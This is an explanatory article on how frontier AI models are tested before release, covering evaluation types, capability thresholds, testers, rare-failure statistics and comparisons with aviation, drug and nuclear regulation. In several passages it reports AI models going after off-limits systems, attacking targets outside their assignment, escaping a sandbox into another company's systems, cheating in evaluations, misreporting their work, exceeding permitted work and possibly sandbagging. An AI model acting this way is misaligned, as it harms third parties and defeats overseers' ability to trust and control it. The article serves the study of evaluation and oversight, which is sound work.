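# Testing frontier AI models before release, and the comparison with aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors

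## What is tested before a frontier model is released, and who tests it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies, and sometimes outside bodies, test each model before release to decide whether to release it and on what terms. This testing is called pre-deployment evaluation.

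There are three kinds of test. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers help it do its best. This help, called elicitation, can include better prompts, software tools, more computing time or extra training. Behavioural evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats on a task it cannot solve honestly. Safeguard evaluations measure how well protections such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs stop people from misusing a capable model.

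OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results of all three kinds for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. On ability, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a fixed set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. To test behaviour, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting, off-limits system within reach. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the off-limits system in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. To test safeguards, OpenAI used requests for forbidden hacking help that included tricks to get around a model's training. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

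Nobody could average those numbers into a grade, partly because they describe different configurations of the product. OpenAI measured Astra's hacking ability with the looser permissions it gives to people doing defensive security work, while ordinary customers get a more restricted version. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a good reason for testing different configurations. To find the upper limit of a dangerous ability, testers should work on the model after its main training but before the developer adds guardrails, using every aid a real attacker might have. To find out whether the guardrails work, they test after the guardrails are added, and again whenever the developer changes the protections, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system. The Forum also describes uplift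 studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have, say, only a web search.

### From checkpoint to release

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, and testing starts on these. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides what follows into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, computer environments meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside. In internal deployment, OpenAI's own employees use the model for practical work. External deployment makes it available to everybody else. The model needs to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

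The reviewers ask whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. During training, when nobody can yet trust the model's behaviour, OpenAI relies on closed environments and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on controls in the surrounding product. OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

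In practice the sequence is untidy, as it was with Astra that summer. Early internal tests suggested that the model might reach "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels, in hacking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company announced on 7 August that it was pausing its internal work with Astra until stricter security was in place. It had not yet determined whether the model was at the Critical level.

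OpenAI took several more weeks to reach its finding. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence of its ability, because the material might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then had it target a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

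OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of behavioural tests that Astra had to pass before employees could use it. Access was restricted at first, then widened to let employees use Astra as a coding agent (a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps with little human help). Automated monitors checked all its tool use and could page a human to stop the work. Internal use also provides evidence for testing safeguards. OpenAI replayed sessions in which an earlier long-running model had pursued misaligned actions on employees' tasks, and found that new monitoring caught considerably more of them.

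Outside organisations also tested Astra. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises to see whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment, which it did in a minority of runs. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by models, had three days to test a near-final version.

None of these outsiders makes the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI published Astra's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, on the day of release, so independent readers could not start checking it until the model was already in use. OpenAI amended the card on three dates that month, correcting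 scores on a health benchmark and explaining more fully what its behavioural tests could not establish, among other changes.

Test results sometimes stop a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted work without checking back. Behaviour was the reason for this decision, although the Forum's taxonomy does not list it as a separate objective.

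### Capability thresholds

A company that decides how much danger to accept only after seeing the test results will find it easy to be lenient. To prevent this, most developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or no release. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, proposed published policies of this kind in 2023. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine state when they would hold back a release, and eight state when they would halt development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability in the tests. Without that, a dangerous model could score below the threshold and be released without the stronger safeguards.

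The thresholds are mostly verbal descriptions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open unprecedented ones. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a human. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal.

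OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold. A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before public release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI released Astra to customers two days after saying that it had crossed the Critical threshold in hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that this model was Critical in hacking, High in biology and chemistry, and the first the company had released at the High level for AI self-improvement. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company must make the harder judgement of whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

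Words such as "meaningful" and "many" also leave room for argument about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Magic and xAI rely more on numerical benchmarks than the other companies do, while Microsoft defends verbal thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. Outsiders can hold a company to a number more easily, but a benchmark on which Astra scores 100% can't show that another model is stronger. The UK institute's longer-term ambition is to tie each threshold to a set of tests and state beforehand which results would count as crossing it.

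Lawmakers have adopted the idea but let developers set the thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

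### Which dangers developers test for

Three dangers recur across the policies in METR's survey. A model might help people make biological weapons, and many policies also include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It might automate or strengthen cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. It might also do AI research at the level of a human expert, which would speed up AI development. Some policies also cover models that could act autonomously, copying themselves to other servers, managing their own operation and earning the money to keep running. A few cover large-scale manipulation, or models that pretend to share their developers' aims.

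Each entry represents a threat model, a plausible path from an ability to a catastrophe. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. The last two criteria explain much of the list. A risk is net new if AI adds something to what people could already do. A harm is irremediable if nobody could undo it once it had started, as with an engineered epidemic. The AI Security Institute used a simpler rule. It put the greatest potential for harm first, and then favoured areas where a government has expertise that companies lack, especially national security.

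Being measurable is one of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk, so a danger can be missing from the tracked list because nobody has a good test for it, not because it is small. In April 2025 OpenAI tracked biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It put long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards into a separate research group, as areas that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet all five criteria. It removed persuasion from the framework. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and describes its approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage.

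### The testers

Developers do most of the testing. They have the unfinished checkpoints, the training data and the computers, and they can start months before anyone else sees the model. But they also have a product to sell, which is the main argument for bringing in a third-party evaluator (a tester from outside the company).

METR is the best known of the private testers. It focuses on what models can do when they work alone on long tasks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups in November 2026 for assessments carried out partly from within the company.

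The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the largest state tester whose methods are public in any detail. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If these find something worrying, staff spend another week or two drawing out the model's abilities by hand and devising new attacks. The deepest tier, with full teams of experts and sometimes trials with human participants, can take several weeks. Apollo, by comparison, had only three days with Astra. The institute also wrote that the science was too new for its results to certify with confidence that a system is safe.

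The Biden administration founded the American counterpart in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency, whose *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name and duties. CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements and concentrates on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, which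 is necessary for testing raw ability. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### Why people look to older industries

The same Associated Press article compares AI testing with car safety, where a US government agency runs crash tests with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. People who work on AI testing often make such comparisons because other industries have already had to settle what to test, who should test it, at what stage, and how to tell whether the results are reliable.

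A new airliner may carry passengers once a regulator has certified its design, after the maker has shown through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that it meets published rules. A company may sell a new drug once a regulator has judged, mainly from controlled trials in people, that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. A nuclear plant may run once a regulator has licensed it, based on a safety analysis showing that the reactor would stay within set limits in a defined list of accidents, most of which nobody could stage for real. In all three fields the regulator can refuse approval, whereas OpenAI's own leadership made the final decision on releasing Astra.

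The broadest comparison so far is Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. Starting in December 2024, the company gathered outside experts on eight fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. They found that strict testing before use, as in aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, gives strong assurance of safety but can be expensive and slow to adapt. These regimes often grew out of well-documented failures and rest on decades of detailed technical standards. AI has few such standards, so copying the testing procedures would not by itself give the same assurance.

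Testing works differently in fields where the tested system depends heavily on a changing environment. In cybersecurity and bank stress tests, it may serve mainly to show where the risks lie, with enforcement a secondary purpose. The pharmaceutical experts pointed to a possible trade-off between heavy testing before approval and monitoring a drug once patients take it. The one finding common to all eight fields was that every testing regime trades safety against other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. The experts also agreed that early choices are hard to scale down or undo.

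Microsoft builds and sells AI, so it has reason to favor the conclusion that strict regimes are slow, but outside experts wrote the case studies. They observed that in genome editing and nanoscience, both general-purpose technologies like AI, experts found it difficult to define risk thresholds in the abstract, because risks become easier to see and assess once somebody applies the technology to a particular use. This is a problem for frontier developers, who set thresholds for models whose uses they cannot list. Their threat models partly address it by specifying a use, a kind of attacker and a harm, but only for the dangers that somebody has thought to write down.

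## What passing a test can prove: the statistics of rare failures

Suppose testers have identified a danger, built a test for it, and run the test many times without seeing a failure. They have learned something about how often the product fails, but they haven't proved that it never does. They can use the same arithmetic to work out how much they have learned, whether the product is a drug, an aircraft computer or an AI model.

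### The rule of three

Say a product fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result has no effect on the next. The product passes a single trial with probability 1 − p and passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, testers want to know how large p could be before the run would have been a surprising piece of luck. By convention they draw the line at a 5% chance, which gives the equation

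(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures, and it is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty test runs of n trials would have no failures. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

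Medicine uses the rule routinely. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember it whenever a report on more than 30 patients gives a complication rate of zero. For smaller samples there is an exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for early trials. With 30 patients, the formula puts the upper limit on the complication rate at 9.5%, and the rule puts it at 10%.

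If 1,500 patients take a new drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. Drug-safety staff also apply this 3/n rule to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 150 of those patients were over 75, the upper bound for that age group is 1 in 50, ten times higher. The same article warns that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is if people read 3/n as an estimate of the rate rather than the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data.

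### One failure in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the maker of an airliner to show that every catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable" and that no single failure can cause one. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how to comply, quantifies "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. This limit applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole.

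It comes from rough arithmetic that British regulators did for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They therefore wanted all system faults together to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Checking that total directly proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share of one per billion flight hours.

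A test would need about 3 billion flight hours without the failure to support this figure on its own, according to the rule of three. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to complete it. Manufacturers therefore calculate the probability from what they know about the parts and the design. The FAA treats the calculated probability as an aid to engineering judgement, and even if it is low enough, a design still fails the requirement if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

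### The 1993 papers on software

An aircraft's mechanical parts wear out and break at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails instead because of mistakes in its design, which are there from the first day. Two papers published in 1993 addressed whether testing could ever show that such mistakes were rare enough for aviation.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, uses a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter per hour than the FAA's figure. A tester running one copy of a system that just met this target would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running ten thousand copies would cut the wait to 114 years, but such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten at once.

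They then considered a more efficient method, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and use the trend to predict the final version's reliability. In data from an earlier experiment, one program still failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed, and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

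Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why fixing bugs improves reliability more and more slowly. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain cause failures less often, and removing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and only another long run without failure can give confidence that it hasn't.

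Their main result uses Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. If the tester starts with no information and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify only 50% confidence that the system will survive the next thousand. Reaching the same confidence for a billion hours would first require a billion hours of testing without failure.

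A tester who starts with well-founded confidence can do better, but the testing then contributes very little. In the simplest version of their model, prior confidence counts as a number of hours already run without failure. Suppose the goal is an even chance of running a million hours without failure, and the budget allows a thousand hours of testing. The tester's prior confidence must then be equivalent to the other 999,000 hours.

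The two papers concern extreme reliability targets, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing works well for modest ones. The extreme target is reasonable for aircraft. They calculate that even at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

### Where engineers get the rest of their confidence

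Much of the confidence that a mechanical part won't fail comes from physics. Engineers can calculate the stress that a load puts on a wing, then build it to carry more than the largest load they expect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this safety margin depends on a known source of stress and smooth behaviour as the stress increases, both of which software normally lacks. A beam that holds twenty tonnes will also hold ten, but a program that handles a complicated input can still fail on a simpler one.

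Passing a test proves even less about a trained neural network, the kind of program behind every frontier model, than about ordinary software. Programmers write the instructions of ordinary software and can inspect them. In a network, training sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody has a theory that predicts from those weights how the network will respond to every new input. A model can refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another, so passing a test with a harder wording doesn't show that it will pass with an easier one.

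Redundancy is a second source of confidence. When three computers vote, the system fails only if at least two are wrong. If each computer fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. Independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware with separate power supplies and casings, but not for software, even when separate teams write the programs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are hard for everybody.

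AI developers use redundancy when they set one model to monitor another. But two models trained on much the same text may well share blind spots, so multiplying their error rates would make the pair look safer than it is. A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. Aviation has had trouble with such hidden failures, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) now requires aircraft makers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight.

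Engineers also analyse the design itself. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that accurate reliability analysis is feasible only if a system has few interacting components and their failures interact in simple ways. Nobody designs a neural network to meet those conditions. Mathematical proof can help with small programs, but it needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has an exact statement of what it means for a model to give no dangerous help.

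The remaining evidence is the record of similar products. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was tried, and the observer started with no opinion about its success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good models in a row, there is therefore still a one in seven chance that the next one is bad. This estimate also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but a successor can be worse, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

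Aviation has not solved this problem for its own software either. The guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could establish one with enough confidence. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and relies on a disciplined development process. The maker checks that the requirements are complete and correct and verifies that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. AI developers can document how they trained a model, but they can't trace each of its behaviours back to a requirement.

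By contrast, a 1991 draft guide from British nuclear regulators, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, never allowed a plant's safety analysis to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that failure rate with 30,000 clean trials, by the rule of three. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. This approach carries over to AI better than most. A developer can limit which systems a model can reach, require human approval for risky actions and keep the means of stopping the model outside its control. If those barriers hold, the model itself needs to be only moderately reliable.

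### Three thousand clean conversations

Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations with a model, looking for one kind of failure, such as usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and find none. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need 3 million conversations without a failure. Automated testing makes that possible, but a person or a program must judge every answer. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

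The rule also helps interpret published scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never targeted the off-limits system in its hacking tests. That result would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3% if there were a hundred runs, or up to 0.3% if there were a thousand.

All of this assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which they seldom are. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that operating systems which run well at one site can run badly at another. Suppose a model fails on a tenth of requests in some unusual format and on no others, and that format makes up 1% of real use. The overall failure rate is 0.1%. If the testers never think of the format, they will see no failures whether they run 3,000 conversations or 3 billion.

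Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real sessions, as OpenAI did with its employees' work. They can also make the test harsher than ordinary use, so that finding no failures is stronger evidence about ordinary users than the rule suggests. But people find new uses for a new model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

Attackers violate the assumption more seriously, because they don't choose inputs at random. A failure rate is an average over inputs, and an attacker needs only one input that works. If one prompt in a billion gets past a safeguard, random testing will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who searches cleverly may find it, use it repeatedly and publish it, and the failure rate may then be close to 100% for everyone who copies it. Aircraft makers design for lightning and bird strikes, but those aren't aimed at an aircraft's weak points.

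The trials may not be independent either. Testers often produce thousands of prompts by varying a few templates. If 3,000 prompts come from 30 templates, and all the prompts from one template pass or fail together, the testers have in effect run 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Failures are also linked after release, because every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same flaws. A prompt that defeats one copy can defeat every copy on the same day. Worn parts in a fleet of aircraft, by contrast, fail at different times, which gives mechanics a chance to find the problem on one aircraft and inspect the others.

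### Whether a test can show that an ability is absent

The rule of three deals with bad luck in sampling. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a problem that more trials cannot remove in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. The two, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. When a model completes a task, testers know for certain that it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and training they gave it.

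Their best example is a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. In the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, the model exploited 5% of these bugs. When Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Running the original test a thousand more times would have made the 5% estimate more precise without showing what the model could do with better tools and methods.

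How much this matters depends on the danger. For misuse by people, testers only have to find more of what the model can do than an attacker would, and they may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, and a hostile state may have more skill and money than the testers. Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is worse for a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes. The model might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out, or deliberately do badly on the test.

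A test result far below a danger threshold is still evidence of safety. If a model can't do the easy steps of making a biological weapon, even with expert help and good tools, it is unlikely to complete the whole process. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a similar point about the rule of three. It argues that people who have seen no failures should use all the information they have, because pretending to know nothing for the sake of caution can lead to bad decisions later.

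A negative result is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but its strength depends on how good the testers are at finding the ability when it is there, which the test score doesn't measure. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that the model has the ability. A negative result cuts that chance to about 2% if the testers would find the ability four times out of five when it was there, but only to about 8% if they would find it one time in five.

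A wide margin doesn't show on its own that a model is safe, either. If someone had set a danger threshold at 50% on the buffer-overflow test, GPT-4 Turbo's 5% would have looked very safe, but the same model with better tools would have scored far above the threshold. An engineer's margin is measured on a scale of known stress. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is probably the effort that testers put into raising its score. If they add better tools, more computing time and extra training, and the score levels off well below the threshold, the margin is some evidence of safety. If the score is still climbing when the time or money runs out, they don't yet know how high it could go.

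Even a real margin can disappear quickly. Many developers' policies rely on a "safety buffer", meaning that weaker warning abilities will appear in tests some time before dangerous ones do. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous abilities may follow sooner than expected, or arrive at the same time as the weaker ones, for instance through a single improvement in technique. A model may also pick up a missing skill from material that a user puts into the conversation. In hacking, the strongest models have no margin left, since OpenAI found that Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold.

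The reply therefore holds for models that stay far below a threshold after a serious effort to raise their scores, and it weakens as models approach it. Barnett and Thiergart themselves rely on margins to some extent. They recommend that developers set their red lines much lower than they would if the tests were reliable. If a model reaches a red line, they recommend that developers stop until they can make a better argument that it is safe.

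## Tests of ability in closed environments, and aircraft certification tests

Testers can miss a model's abilities at any step of a capability evaluation, from choosing tasks to interpreting the results. Most of the examples here come from hacking tests, which are the best documented.

### How testers run a capability evaluation

Testers begin with a set of tasks, which for hacking are often "capture the flag" challenges. AISI explains that in these a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The flag is a string of text that the model could hardly get any other way, so producing it is good evidence of success. In one recent comparison AISI used 70 small tasks, including some that a data analyst with little knowledge of hacking could do and others that required deep expertise.

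A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, testers add a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results to the model, which uses them to generate its next command. This happens inside a sandbox, which testers reset for each attempt. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, and METR and Apollo Research both use it.

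The testers also set a budget, usually in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test. No model they used could take in that much text at once. In their main experiment, whenever the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with the model's own summary of it.

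Models behave partly at random, so testers give each model several attempts at a task, often five. They can then report the average success rate or the share of tasks that the model solved at least once. These figures can differ greatly. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can try again, and the lower one if a failed attempt would raise the alarm.

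Scoring is simple when a program can check for the flag or run the model's code. On long tasks, testers may count the milestones the model reached. They often use another model to grade written answers, which adds grading errors.

Finally, somebody should read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's own practice, gives two reasons. Two models may have the same success rate even though one of them took disruptive actions or misreported its progress. And when a test relies on many pieces of software, a model may fail because of a bug in one of them. Reading transcripts also reveals cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 in all of its hacking evaluations.

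### Building a realistic closed environment

Capture-the-flag tasks isolate single skills. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, writes that AISI stopped relying on versions of public challenges because they were too simple, lacked realism and rarely included the monitoring a real defender would have. AISI began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software.

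An early range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that the attacker has already entered. The model must complete 32 steps to reach the final objective, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do so. Because the steps build on one another, the range tests whether a model can plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes.

Agents that browse the web need a different kind of test environment. The live web changes constantly, so nobody could repeat a test exactly, and an agent tested there could do harm. In November 2026, Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* described the Chrome security team's solution, a synthetic web of simulated sites for testing Chrome's browsing agent.

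Suppose a tester asks the agent to download a podcast from YouTube. The agent works out that it should go to youtube.com, and the address bar shows that address. But the browser runs in a sandbox that intercepts the connection and passes it to a local program, which returns an imitation of the site. Chrome is built to block this sort of interception because criminals use it too, so the team installed its own certificate authority in the test browser to make Chrome accept the imitation as genuine. The team used the real address because the engineers found that one obviously belonging to a test, though much easier to set up, made the agent suspect a test and might change its behaviour.

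The imitation sites also have to work. A shop needs a basket that keeps its contents and a multi-page checkout, or the agent being tested may notice that something is wrong. Google uses other AI agents to build the sites. One writes the specification, another writes the code, and others click through the site and report faults until it works. Every test starts from an identical clean copy, so nothing the tested agent does in one run can affect the next.

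This gives engineers a web that they can repeat exactly and fill with hostile content at will, but it holds only what a person or agent thought to put there. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues more generally that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises.

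Closing an environment completely is also hard. In April 2026 AISI reported putting an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Three months later, models in an OpenAI hacking test got out of their sandbox and broke into another company's systems.

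### Elicitation and the computing budget

A model's score depends heavily on its prompts, scaffold, tools and budget, so elicitation takes repeated rounds. Testers run the model, find where it went wrong, improve the set-up and run it again. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first guidance agreed by a network of ten governments' testing bodies, which includes advice on how to do this.

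McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a few simple aids helped models. They gave the models far more tokens than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows the average gain from the larger token budget alone.

| Test | Subject | Largest typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
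| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the top two tests varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The two software tests improved little because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack.

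Feedback matters for the same reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it didn't. A hacker usually gets such feedback automatically, because an attack either works or doesn't, but someone asking a model for a scientific fact does not.

A generous set-up can also overstate what a user would get. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, in runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests. Counting the best attempt is still reasonable for dangers where an attacker can try many times.

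Larger token budgets change test results most in hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical tests allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so steady gains require exponentially more computing.

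An average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60. The total cost of testing is higher because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If a developer's threshold lay between those figures, the token budget would determine whether the model crossed it.

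Hacking scores have mostly not levelled off, even at these token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds on the models' ability.

### Time horizons

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. AISI therefore also reports a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on over a third of its small hacking tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then used each model's successes and failures to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, this was 16 minutes with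 a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold increase per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold per year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend. AISI could not yet say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

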